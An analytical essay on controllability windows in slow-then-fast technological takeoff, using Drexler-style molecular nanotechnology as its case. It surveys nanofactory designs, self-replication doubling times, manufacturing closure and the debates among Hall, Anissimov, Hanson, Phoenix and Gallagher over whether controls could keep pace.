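# Controllability windows in slow-then-fast technological takeoff: the case of molecular nanotechnology

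## Molecular nanotechnology and the idea of a controllability window

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which programmed machines position molecules or atoms to build precise products. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built a nanofactory, the desktop-sized production system at the centre of the proposal, or any of the self-copying machines that would go into one. The idea matters to the study of technological risk because it comes with a definite forecast of slow progress for decades, while people do all the work, followed by very fast growth once the machines can make more machines. A controllability window is the period in such a takeoff when people can recognise the danger and their controls on it can still work.

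The word "nanotechnology" now mostly refers to things other than what Drexler proposed. Later writers often call his proposal "molecular manufacturing" or "atomically precise manufacturing", partly to distinguish it from these. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the risks of the field, counts carbon nanotubes, scanning tunnelling microscopes and DNA origami (DNA that folds itself into planned shapes) as nanotechnology but not as molecular manufacturing, because none of them allows programmable production of large objects. The United States budget for 2015 provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, at a time when Open Philanthropy could find no focused programme aimed at Drexler's proposal.

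The main danger is from weapons. Nanofactories would probably make new weapons easier to develop, and would let a very small industrial base produce them quickly and cheaply, especially since a nanofactory could also build more nanofactories. "Grey goo" is the better-known scenario, in which tiny free-living replicators outcompete organic life and consume the Earth's resources. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design such replicators on purpose. Both he and Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, expected other risks to arise first.

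### Mechanosynthesis, fabricators and nanofactories

Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, whereas chemists normally mix reagents and let random motion bring the molecules together. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started, describes the basic cycle on its page *What is a Nanofactory?* A tool approaches the surface of a workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms at a chosen spot, then withdraws and recharges. Thousands of repetitions would build up a part. Laboratories can do a little of this. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms on a silicon surface at four degrees above absolute zero and extended some into chains of four.

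A fabricator, called an "assembler" in older texts, is a single nanoscale machine that can build parts of about its own size and complexity. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) assumes a fabricator that can make parts from feedstock and assemble them into devices about as complex as itself, all within its own small volume. Phoenix wanted to know how much work would remain once someone else had designed the fabricator and the chemistry inside it.

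That would leave the nanofactory, a system of many fabricators that builds large products, including more nanofactories. In Phoenix's design, each fabricator makes one "nanoblock" per production cycle, a cube about 200 nanometres wide, roughly the size of the fabricator itself. Machinery then joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide, eight of those into the next size up, and so on. After about eighteen such steps, the cubes are five centimetres wide, and a factory about a metre across delivers eight of them per cycle. Eight such cubes contain roughly 10^17 nanoblocks, so the factory needs roughly 10^17 fabricators working in parallel under computer control.

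The inputs are ordinary: simple hydrocarbons such as propane or acetylene, electricity, and some means of cooling. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a tabletop version of the design would make 4 kilograms of product in three hours and could duplicate itself in as little as twelve.

### The soft route and the hard route

The soft route, one of two proposed ways to get there, starts from biomolecules, which already assemble themselves into designed shapes in water. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler sketched an early machine of this kind that resembles a 3D printer working in solution. Stepper motors move the head about a nanometre at a time, the head strips protective chemical groups from chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks drift in from the liquid and bind there. Such machines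 would build more capable ones that depend less on the liquid, and the series would end with dry nanofactories working in hard materials.

The hard route starts from scanning probe microscopes, whose tips can move single atoms. Its supporters, including the Nanofactory Collaboration, want to go straight to diamondoid, meaning diamond and other solids of similar stiffness and strength. The Collaboration regarded work on softer materials as a detour. Among the experts Open Philanthropy consulted, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about the hard route, while Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone thought the soft route more likely to yield progress.

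Drexler sees a continuous gradient between soft and hard systems. Soft systems are fairly simple to make with current techniques but difficult to design. He thinks hard systems are simple to design, but nobody can make them yet. This affects the length of any slow phase because it encourages design-ahead, which means designing products or later machines before the tools to build them exist. A group that learned to make hard structures might already have a large stock of finished designs.

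Whether either route ends in a nanofactory is an open question. Open Philanthropy reports that a US National Academy of Sciences committee, which reviewed the matter at the request of Congress, identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the committee did not trust them as a forecast, because nobody could yet predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems would reach. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. It had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, although its few pages on the subject seem to address the mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation* more than the factories of *Nanosystems*. Jones favoured soft methods but doubted that they would ever lead to hard machinery. Every number for the fast phase therefore comes from a calculation about machines that may be impossible.

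### Why progress would be slow and then fast

A single fabricator would make almost nothing. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so, as Phoenix points out, a machine that places a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Useful output requires enormous numbers of fabricators, and the obvious way to get them is to have fabricators build more fabricators.

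In 1986 Drexler calculated how quickly self-replicating machines could multiply, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce. He supposed a replicator of one billion atoms that handles a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as fast as a bacterium under good conditions. If every copy also made copies, there would be 2^36, or over 68 billion, after ten hours, compared with 36 if the first machine did all the copying. In less than a day, the population would weigh a ton.

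If the atoms are carbon, the 68 billion machines present after ten hours weigh about a milligram. Their total weight reaches a ton about eight hours later, and half of that is added in the last 1,000 seconds. Someone who kept the bottle on a kitchen scale would see no change for most of the day.

The doubling time is the time it takes for the number or capacity of the machines to double. It stays short only if the system has a high degree of closure, meaning that it can make a large share of its own parts. A semiconductor plant cannot manufacture another semiconductor plant, which is why, according to a passage quoted by Freitas and Merkle, each generation of plants costs more than the one before. A system with full closure needs only raw material, energy and instructions. With less than full closure, growth has to wait for outside suppliers to provide the missing parts.

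In the slow phase, progress is gradual and depends on human effort and outside suppliers, while in the fast phase the technology drives its own growth. Takeoff is the passage from the slow phase to the end of the fast phase (writers on AI use the word for the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability). In nanotechnology, the step between the phases is bootstrapping, which means using each machine to build a larger one, from a single fabricator up to a full nanofactory. Phoenix thought this might happen "quite soon" after the first fabricator, though he added that nobody could estimate the time with any certainty because it would include debugging and redesign.

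### How long the window lasts

The window opens when people can recognise the danger and some control on it can work. It closes when the controls fail, perhaps because the machines have become too numerous to find or because too many groups can build them. Because of the second possibility, it matters how far the first group to reach a capability is ahead of the next. During this lead time, a control has to bind only that group.

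Nothing guarantees that there is a window. Controls may fail before anyone can see what they were needed for. And a window that does exist is useful only if it is longer than the time people need to decide and act:

$$t_{\text{close}} - t_{\text{open}} > t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

For a population of machines that doubles at a steady rate, the time left after a warning is easy to work out. Let *T* be the doubling time, and suppose the machines become dangerous at some quantity *Q*. The warning comes when a fraction *f* of that quantity exists. After a further time *t* the quantity has grown to $fQ \cdot 2^{t/T}$, and setting this equal to *Q* gives

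$$t = T \log_2(1/f)$$

If a warning comes at one millionth of the dangerous quantity, about 20 doublings remain, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.9. Those doublings take 60 hours if the doubling time is three hours, or 20 years if it is one year.

The three-hour figure is close to one of Drexler's own. His *Nanosystems* lists, among other capabilities, production systems that double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. In 2015, however, he told Open Philanthropy that a nanofactory could make the parts for another metre-scale nanofactory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. At that rate, the same warning would leave five and a half hours. Freitas and Merkle give twelve hours for the tabletop design, which would leave ten days.

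Doubling time affects the length of the window much more than early detection does. A detector a thousand times more sensitive adds only ten doublings, which extends the window from 60 hours to 90. Slowing the machines from one doubling every three hours to one a day would extend it from 60 hours to 20 days.

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but shortages of feedstock, energy or cooling would slow the growth and better designs would speed it up. It also gives only an outer limit, because a control can fail long before the machines reach the dangerous quantity. For example, a rule that no nanofactory may leave a guarded site fails when the first one leaves, and *f* may then be far below a millionth.

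People could also act on laboratory results, years before the first fabricator exists. The formula does not cover this kind of warning, because there is no population to double yet. Much of the disagreement about nanotechnology is about whether people would act that early.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, raised the doubt about early action before the debate on nanotechnology began, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) sets out his two conditions for avoiding a technology's harm: people must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The same conditions open a controllability window. Collingridge thought that they seldom hold at the same time, because control is easy early on, when the need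 for it is unclear, and has become expensive and slow by the time the need is clear.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time those were obvious, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things. Collingridge concluded that people should give up on prediction and prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo.

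Croy objects to this advice because making a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone who can predict nothing about the technology cannot tell how much to spend. He also argues that the effects of most technologies can be partly predicted. For example, the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908.

The historical record also counts against the dilemma in its strictest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds considerable success. Sometimes the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. In civil aviation and nuclear power, competent organisations could build precaution into equipment and routines. Regulators often started late, for example when millions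 of dirty cars were already on the road, and then caught up. But the article counts this pattern as success only where natural systems are resilient enough to rule out sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

Molecular nanotechnology fits Collingridge's scheme badly at both the early and late stages. Writers described its possible harms in 1986, before there was any machine to regulate, so some foresight is available, but people do not agree that the machine can exist. At the late stage, control of the car became slow and expensive but stayed possible for decades. After a fast phase with a doubling time of hours, societies might not have the decades they have usually used to catch up and escape the dilemma.

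Some writers expect the slow phase to give enough time to respond, and the people Open Philanthropy spoke with thought that a close observer of the field would be very unlikely to be surprised by dangerous capabilities unless the work was done in secret. Others expect growth after the first fabricator to be too fast for any institution to keep up with. A third group thinks people must create the window in advance, for instance by building only nanofactories that can make a narrow range of products, as Drexler recommended in 2015.

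## The case that slow development leaves time for control

J. Storrs Hall expected the first nanofactories to be poor machines that would need decades of improvement before they could conquer the world. He was arguing with Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future. Their exchange began when Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute in *Self-replicating nanofactories?* (April 2009), disputed Anissimov's claim that people could hardly manage self-replicating machines without disaster.

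Anissimov admitted that the first nanofactory would have rigid chemistry and few product designs, and might need a lot of electricity and cooling. But he predicted that once a system was good enough for wide adoption, nanofactories and their products would multiply almost exponentially unless someone seriously restricted the nanofactories' ability to copy themselves.

### Poor first machines and billion-dollar plants

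Hall answered in the Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* that the early machines would barely work. One might build with DNA and protein and another with diamondoid in a high vacuum, but skilled scientists would have to guide either one through thousands of steps to make one more gadget of the same material. The inputs would be expensive, and a machine would be very unlikely to copy itself before it broke down.

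Hall compared having an early nanofactory to having ENIAC, the American electronic computer, in 1946. Very few people could get anything useful out of it, and computers developed for decades before anyone had to worry about internet viruses. Even an advanced nanofactory would be of little use if it arrived early, because its owner would be like someone in 1946 with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, no software, and only panel switches for entering programs in binary. Hall also said that computers have improved about ten times as fast as industry in general. He expected physical production to improve at the slower rate at first, though it might catch up later.

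The comparison leaves out how useful a crude machine can be for the right task. Britain's Colossus computers, which were running before ENIAC, did little except help break German ciphers, but that was very valuable in wartime. A nanofactory that could make only one product might be similarly important.

Anissimov preferred to compare nanofactories with microchips. Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?* quotes his argument that a nanofactory would have more moving parts and computers than a typical $100 million factory, far too many to manage by hand, so its basic operations would have to be automatic before it worked at all. Engineers would already have met the main difficulties while working with single assemblers or small groups of them. The disagreement was partly about terms, since Hall used "nanofactory" loosely and Anissimov meant the finished desktop system. Both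 could be right if Hall's decades of bad machines came before Anissimov's first nanofactory. Control would then depend on whether outsiders could follow the work during those decades.

In the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, Hall argued that a billion-dollar factory will always outproduce a million-dollar one, just as people kept building supercomputers after desktop computers had overtaken the older ones. Industrial plants could therefore make tabletop nanofactories long before tabletop nanofactories could make each other. The household model would be as common as a laser printer and could make almost anything except programmable mechanosynthetic equipment.

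Specialised machinery does each job faster and more cheaply than a universal constructor. In his first post for the Foresight Institute, Hall estimated that a universal constructor would take months to do what specialised mills do in milliseconds, and concluded that only researchers would want one. Running one legally would already require a separate licence for every regulated substance it could make. If he is right, only a few large plants will be able to make new nanofactories during most of the slow phase, and governments can find and license large plants.

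Hall expected the governments that already have nuclear weapons to advance furthest and fastest. They would have no real reason to upset the existing order. They already watch for rivals trying to gain an edge through advanced technology, and nanotechnology would make this monitoring easier. Hall conceded that national laboratories, and even major university laboratories, could be a threat, as he thought they already were in biotechnology. He wanted the same safeguards in those laboratories, along with additional ones.

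The policy that goes with this view is for "a responsible mainstream" to develop the technology promptly, as the best defence against development by others. Hall presented this as the Foresight Institute's own policy. It would lengthen the lead of the groups Hall trusted, but it would also end the slow phase sooner.

Hall accepted that a fast phase would come. In his model, factories speed up as they grow, and people with a nanofactory as complex as Anissimov's would be "within a month" of replacing the entire infrastructure of the Earth. But he expected that month to come late, after limited nanofactories had been in ordinary use for a long time. By then, capable AI inside the factories and their products would be ready to catch an attacker's devices. A month is too short to negotiate or enforce a treaty, so on Hall's account people would have to settle nearly all their controls during the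 slow phase.

### Hanson's five assumptions

Hall's forecast depends on the order in which abilities arrive. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, written by the economist Robin Hanson for a workshop in 2003, splits the radical vision of nanotechnology into five assumptions, each added to the ones before it. Hanson wanted to identify what each scenario assumes about production and its costs, and he took no side in the technical disputes.

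| Assumption | What would be true | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | Chemistry that works at a bearable cost |
| General plants | General-purpose plants displace most specialised ones | Savings on design, retooling and mass-produced plants that outweigh the efficiency of special machines |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing | Almost full automation, including diagnosis and repair |
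| Over-capacity | Local plants stand idle most of the time, as home computers do | Plants so fast and cheap that idleness costs little |
| Self-reproduction | A local plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A solution to a design problem that Hanson thought very hard |

The first four assumptions could bring large changes without giving anyone a sudden lead. Atomic precision might bring cheaper computers and tiny medical implants. With local production, hobbyists could design goods at home, people would share stolen designs, and companies that owned the technical standards could dominate the economy as Intel and Microsoft dominated personal computers. With over-capacity, most of a product's price would cover design, marketing and regulation. But people would still have to build and sell the plants that make these goods, and competitors could anticipate them.

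Hanson foresaw a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing" cost advantage only with self-reproduction, and it would go to the first commercial or military power to achieve it. He thought the size of the advantage would depend on production costs just before that point. Its suddenness would depend on how long a plant takes to copy itself, how far ahead the first group is in development, and the supply of product designs that exploit the lower cost.

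Slow development helps most with the earlier costs. If cheap general plants are already widespread, a plant that copies itself saves its owner little. Hanson (2003) estimated in a mailing-list message, *Social Implications of Nanotech*, that manufacturing makes up about 15% of the cost of most consumer goods, and that the physical capital used in it makes up about a third of that share. On these figures, free factories would cut prices by only about 5%. Phoenix, whose nanofactory design assumed a working fabricator, replied that labour, transport and warehousing costs would fall too. The estimate is also of little use for weapons, because an attacker may care more about how many it can make in a week than about the price of each.

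Hanson also suggested that if self-copying factories are much harder to design than ordinary ones, many ordinary factories may exist before the first self-copying one appears, and the change will be mild. Phoenix (2003), in a reply under the same title, called the ordinary factory a straw man. He doubted that anyone could build a human-scale mechanosynthetic factory except by bootstrapping it from a much smaller one, so the ability to copy would have to come first.

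A machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would need about 60 doublings to grow into a factory of one cubic metre. At a month per doubling, this would take five years, but Phoenix did not think competitors would wait that long. If one competitor began growing a factory from a design that needed two years, a rival could spend the first year improving the design until it needed only one, with a doubling time of about six days, and still finish at the same time.

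Phoenix's objection is strong for mechanosynthesis but weaker for other general-purpose manufacturing equipment, such as advanced 3D printers. He granted that printers might produce some of the same effects, but doubted that splitting the change into two equal steps would soften it enough.

Two days later, in a second reply, Phoenix (2003) gave the slow view some support. He thought that if general technological trends led to something equivalent around 2050, give or take 15 years, it "would not be a big deal", whereas a flood of products in 2010–2015 would be a very big deal. Those years have passed without a fabricator, so by his reckoning the milder case has become more likely, provided that other manufacturing closes the gap in the meantime.

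### How a machine can partly copy itself

Self-reproduction looks like a single step in Hanson's list, but engineers can approach it by degrees. A NASA study from 1980, published in *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), proposed four development phases for a factory that would copy itself on the Moon:

- **Phase A:** A robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from parts that people supply, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate then has to do the same.
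- **Phase B:** The arm receives extra parts and also assembles useful products.
- **Phase C:** The arm receives only ingots, bars and sheets. It has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
- **Phase D:** The system receives only ores and soil.

A robot in Phase A already copies itself in a loose sense, but only while people deliver parts. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two phases and Phase D to be the hardest. Each part the factory can't make requires another machine, which may itself need parts the factory can't make. This process ends only if each new part requires, on average, fewer than one further new part. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

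Closure also covers energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts but takes instructions from people on Earth still depends on them.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90–96% closure was attainable in particular applications. The remainder consisted of "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. The NASA team calculated that full closure would require processing 45 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory if the factory was built from 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms if it used the 84 elements they took from American industry. More than 90% closure would require only 2 to 14 kilograms in every case they considered. The chapter's section on *Feasibility* therefore suggests that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

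This supports Hall's side. An owner who can buy the missing parts cheaply has little reason to learn to make them, so partial closure can last a long time.

Suppose that suppliers deliver a fixed mass *s* of outside parts each day, that each machine has mass *m*, and that the machines can make a share *c* of that mass themselves. The largest number of new machines per day is then

$$n = \frac{s}{(1-c)\,m}$$

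Raising closure from 90% to 99% cuts the outside share from a tenth to a hundredth, so the same deliveries are enough for ten times as many machines. But output is still proportional to *s*, so if suppliers halve their deliveries, the number of new machines halves too.

To illustrate the effect on growth, suppose that there is one machine at the start, that a machine can copy itself in one day when it has all the parts, and that each day's delivery weighs as much as ten whole machines. Suppose also that nobody saves unused parts.

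| Closure | Most new machines per day | Machines after 30 days | Lead over a rival who started a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 2,400 | 1.4 times |
| 99% | 1,000 | 21,000 | 1.5 times |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 176,000 | 1.7 times |
| 100% | no limit from parts | 1.07 billion | 128 times |

With partial closure, the population keeps doubling for a week or two and then grows by the same number every day. Raising closure from 90% to 99.9% makes the population after a month about 70 times larger, and reaching 100% makes it another 6,000 times larger. Gradual progress towards closure can therefore have an abrupt effect on growth.

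In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues modelled a lunar industry that would gradually stop importing electronics. Successive generations of equipment would make 90%, 95%, 99% and finally 100% of their electronics on the Moon. If the industry kept growing exponentially without the last steps, the mass of imported electronics would have to grow exponentially too.

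In one version of the model, operators run the factories at half speed until closure is complete. The industry stays at around 100 tonnes for several generations and then grows rapidly. The slower start reduces the mass launched from Earth from 41 tonnes to 12 but delays the benefits by about eight years. Anyone who judged the project by its size would see a plateau while it was becoming able to grow without help.

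### The missing part as a control point

As long as a machine needs a part that it cannot make, whoever supplies the part can limit the number of machines. The supplier does not have to know where the machines are, which is useful because anything small that multiplies quickly is hard to detect. This control works best if the part has few suppliers and no good substitute.

A designer could also create the dependence on purpose. Freitas and Merkle describe a system of specialised machines that Hall designed in 1999. No machine could copy itself, but together they could make every machine in the set. Withholding one essential kind of machine could therefore keep the others from multiplying.

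The control weakens as closure rises, because less material has to leak. At 90% closure, a smuggler needs 100 kilograms of parts for every tonne of new machines, but at 99.9% one kilogram is enough, so the same hidden stockpile supports a hundred times as much new machinery. An embargo also gives its target a reason to make the missing parts itself. A company would probably stop at 95% closure because the remaining parts are cheaper to buy, but a government cut off from its supplier might pay almost any price to be able to make the last 5%.

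Nanofactories may have no natural missing part. For large machines, the usual candidate is microchips, because a chip plant is so much heavier than its product. Freitas and Merkle estimate that several tons of equipment produce chips weighing a few ounces, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1, and that the equipment would need 24 days to make its own weight in chips. They contrast this with a manipulator arm that Drexler designed for molecular manufacturing, which has about four million atoms in some 50 parts and is therefore only about 50 times heavier than an average part. At a million atoms per second, the arm would handle its own mass in four seconds.

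The raw materials would not help much with control either. The NASA figures show that closure is easier with fewer elements, and a diamondoid factory fed on simple hydrocarbons would need very few. This all depends on a chemistry that nobody has demonstrated at such speeds. If it works, the dependence on outside suppliers that slows ordinary machines could disappear soon after the first fabricator is built, unless designers deliberately keep it.

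### Whether rivals would advance in step

Hall's reassurance also requires that nobody gets far ahead, or that whoever does has no wish to exploit the lead. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) gives a reason to expect rivals to stay close. Hanson thought futurists habitually exaggerate how independent a future technology will be, perhaps because human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. In the past, small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones, and Hanson expected future factories to depend on everyone else for a long time.

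A small group could outgrow the world only if progress in its field depended solely on advances in that field and the group could keep producing those advances at will. Hanson wrote that the world had "not yet seen a technology fitting this description". He also pointed out that atomic control alone would not produce a general nanofactory. The factory would need complete automation, including quality control, waste management and error recovery, which he thought required AI far beyond what existed then. AI has advanced a great deal since, so this obstacle is now smaller.

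Hanson's argument is strongest while closure is partial. Groups that buy parts from the same suppliers and learn from each other's results will tend to move together. In the table, a rival who starts a week late still has about 70% as many machines as the leader after a month at 90% closure, but less than 1% at full closure. Full closure ends the need for the trade in parts that ties the groups together. They might still need each other's designs, which is why Hanson's list of factors includes the supply of designs.

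Progress can therefore be gradual for the world without being gradual for each group. Suppose that 20 groups are working towards full closure and that one achieves it each year. The number that have succeeded would rise steadily for two decades, much like the smooth history of computing that Hall had in mind. Yet each group could go from depending on suppliers to growing without them in a few weeks. By the time the second group succeeded, the first would have been growing for a year, limited only by energy, materials and its own restraint.

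Rivals only have to be close enough that the leader's head start is short compared with the doubling time. At the six-day doubling time that Phoenix considered, a week's lead would give the leader a little over twice as many machines, which a rival with a large conventional arsenal might be able to tolerate. If machines took a year to double, a lead of several months would hardly matter. With Drexler's nanofactory, which could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, even a day's lead would be decisive unless energy, cooling or a lack of useful designs held the leader back.

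Hall responds to the concern about a large lead by arguing that the leaders would be major powers with no reason to use it, and that they would watch each other. That monitoring would have to track more than the number of nanofactories or their total output, which would differ little between a country at 99% closure and one about to reach 100%. Inspectors would need to know which parts each plant still buys from outside, and a government close to full closure could hide its progress by continuing to buy parts it could already make.

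## The case that the fast phase outruns control

Hall foresaw decades of poor nanofactories, but Anissimov expected engineers to solve the main problems on single fabricators or small groups of them, before anyone had a complete factory. Futurismic's summary of his argument compares the smallest copying unit to a transistor, which either works or doesn't and which no user could repair. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, Anissimov wrote that the first model might become one of the most widely distributed.

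Manufacturing in general has improved slowly for centuries, so Anissimov's side has to explain why nanotechnology should be different. Phoenix offered an explanation in November 2003, in reply to Hanson's description of the view that nanotechnology would simply continue the trend towards more precise and more automated production. Phoenix said that engineers can improve some technologies much faster than others. Computers improved rapidly after the invention of the transistor, and could not have done so with vacuum tubes. People who expect only the gradual trend are assuming that nanotechnology will bring no comparable manufacturing technique.

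Phoenix also doubted that specialised machines would keep the advantage Hall attributed to them. He imagined a general-purpose molecular plant in a local convenience store. It would probably make an item in less time than it takes to ship one, so the store would have little reason to stock goods from specialised factories. Owners could enlarge such plants in slack periods. Phoenix suggested that this might increase capacity by only 10% a week, which would still multiply it 140-fold in a year.

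The transistor is a convenient example because it already existed when engineers began to improve it. Nobody has a fabricator, so the comparison shows that a jump is possible but is little evidence of how likely one is.

### From one fabricator to a desktop factory

In his 2003 design, Phoenix calculated the shortest time in which a single fabricator could grow into a desktop nanofactory through a series of machines, each building another with twice its capacity. He measured this time in production cycles. A fabricator makes one nanoblock per cycle.

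The first 12 doublings take two cycles each and produce 4,096 fabricators. Machines this small need no spare parts and no computers of their own. The 4,096 fabricators then spend three cycles building a production module, a box about 16 thousandths of a millimetre wide that contains a computer and thousands of fabricators, some of them spares. A full-sized factory contains 2^44 of these modules, or about 18 trillion, so 44 more doublings are necessary, and each takes at least five cycles. The total is

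$$12 \times 2 + 3 + 44 \times 5 = 247$$

which Phoenix rounded up to between 250 and 300.

The later doublings take longer because much of a large factory makes nothing. The finished factory produces four kilograms per cycle but weighs more than nine, since it also needs walls, computers, spare fabricators and machinery for moving blocks. Repairs also add time. Background radiation would disable about one fabricator in ten million during each cycle, leaving a full-sized factory with roughly ten billion missing or faulty blocks. A block with the wrong surface could spoil the assembly at a much later stage, so the factory would have to spend another cycle making replacements first.

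Nobody knows how long a cycle would take. Phoenix started from a fabricator Merkle had designed on paper, which would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Sending the machine its instructions as pressure pulses through a liquid slowed it down. Merkle calculated that the same mechanism could run ten times faster without the pulses, which gives a cycle of about three hours. He also told Phoenix that a further tenfold increase "should work if you're careful", which would cut the cycle to about 15 minutes. Phoenix thought 15 minutes might be too aggressive and called three hours "plausible, though not defensible".

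| Time per cycle | 250–300 cycles | Last ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 3 days | 12.5 hours |
| 3 hours | 31–38 days | 6 days |
| 28 hours | 10–12 months | 58 days |

In Phoenix's middle case, the process would take about 40 days. Halfway through, the machine would weigh less than half a milligram. Six days before the end, with ten doublings to go, it would weigh about nine grams and have a thousandth of its final capacity. Inspectors would have more than a month to act if they knew about the first fabricator, but less than a week if they waited for noticeable output.

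The 40-day figure covers only fabrication and assumes that all of the roughly 60 machines in the series work the first time. Phoenix thought that debugging and redesign might be fairly quick because the design uses only two basic plans, one for the production module and one for stacking modules into larger units.

If engineers spent one extra week debugging each of the 60 machines, the fabricator's speed would hardly matter. The project would take about 15 months with three-hour cycles and 14 months with 15-minute cycles. Speed would matter again once the first factory was finished, because copying it requires no new designs.

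### From one factory to millions

In *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry*, Anissimov calculated how quickly nanofactories might spread if a ten-kilogram factory of Phoenix's type could duplicate itself in 15 hours and every duplicate did the same. After 28 rounds, or about 18 days, one factory would become more than 200 million, enough for most households in a large country. He allowed another week for distribution. The internet, by comparison, took about 15 years to reach half of American households. Anissimov set his example on 1 January 2020 and expected people to know how to build a desktop nanofactory by then, but they did not.

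Anissimov acknowledged that early nanofactories would probably need a lot of power and feedstock, which would delay growth. The delay would be long on Phoenix's estimate that each kilogram of product would take up to 250 kilowatt-hours, including cooling. In the last of Anissimov's rounds, 100 million factories would each build another in 15 hours. Together they would draw about 17 terawatts, more than four times as much electricity as the world generates.

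Far fewer factories could still be dangerous. Phoenix calculated that a large, one-gigawatt power station could supply enough energy to make 12,000 nanofactories a day, or nearly 100 tonnes of machinery. One factory and its descendants would reach that rate in about eight days. The same energy could instead make nearly 100 tonnes of weapons a day.

After those eight days, growth would depend on finding more power. Phoenix's alternative to the power station was solar collectors, which would cover about four square miles for each gigawatt. A government could see the collectors from a satellite. Energy use might therefore be a better sign of the fast phase than the factories, which would fit in ordinary buildings, but it would become obvious only after the first week of growth.

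Phoenix's own organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, saw the design as a reason to start work on controls. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, the Center's executive director, Mike Treder, reported the worry that the capability might arrive before adequate means of controlling it. He was concerned about misuse: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might."

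### Objections to Phoenix's design

Karl Gallagher, who blogged as selenite0 (2004), thought engineers could make the basic design work, but he did not believe it could copy itself or grow from a single fabricator at anything like the speed Phoenix described.

Gallagher's main objection was that a new factory drawing 200 kilowatts is useless until it has a substantial power supply and a cooling plant, which might take much longer to build than the factory itself. Phoenix replied that he had always intended to have a large cooling plant but had not calculated its mass.

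That omission could make the timeline much too short. Suppose each factory needs 200 kilograms of power and cooling equipment, all made by the existing factory. At four kilograms every three hours, this would take just over six days. A complete copy would then take almost a week, compared with half a day for the factory alone, and Anissimov's 28 rounds would take about six months.

Gallagher also disputed Phoenix's estimate that moving and joining the blocks would take a few seconds per cycle. His own estimate was 23 minutes, even after he accepted Phoenix's explanation that cranes at every stage would work in parallel. The extra time would lengthen a three-hour cycle by about an eighth but would more than double a 15-minute one, so the objection mainly weakens the three-day case.

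Phoenix argued that routine breakdowns would happen only if chemical bonds broke under little strain, which he considered extremely unlikely, or if the design had a fault, which engineers could find and correct. Gallagher replied that nobody can prevent every error. He expected trouble from contaminated feedstock, reactive molecules leaking into the vacuum and fragments breaking off experimental products, and he wanted a factory that could cope with errors after they happened. Phoenix's argument is reasonable for wear but does not address contamination. The design's spare fabricators could replace single units that fail at random, but a contaminant that spread through the working space might disable neighbouring units and their spares.

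Gallagher concluded that the first self-copying system would reproduce slowly and make worse products than dedicated factories. He expected better versions to come with experience but did not estimate how long that would take. Phoenix thought that any likely delay would be too short, because "even a year is *not* enough time to make policy". If Phoenix was right about policy, the fast phase might outrun control even if Gallagher was right about the engineering. In the example above, the support equipment would extend the time from 18 days to six months, and few countries have negotiated and enforced an arms treaty that quickly.

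Phoenix later described a longer path to the fast phase. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he repeated that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month. But he now expected several milestones on the way to exponential growth: nanoscale computers inside the machines, assembly lines to replace robot arms, and materials that were both strong and conductive enough. He thought the materials in particular could cause delay. In 2003 he had assumed that the chemistry used for the fabricator would also provide most of what the factory needed.

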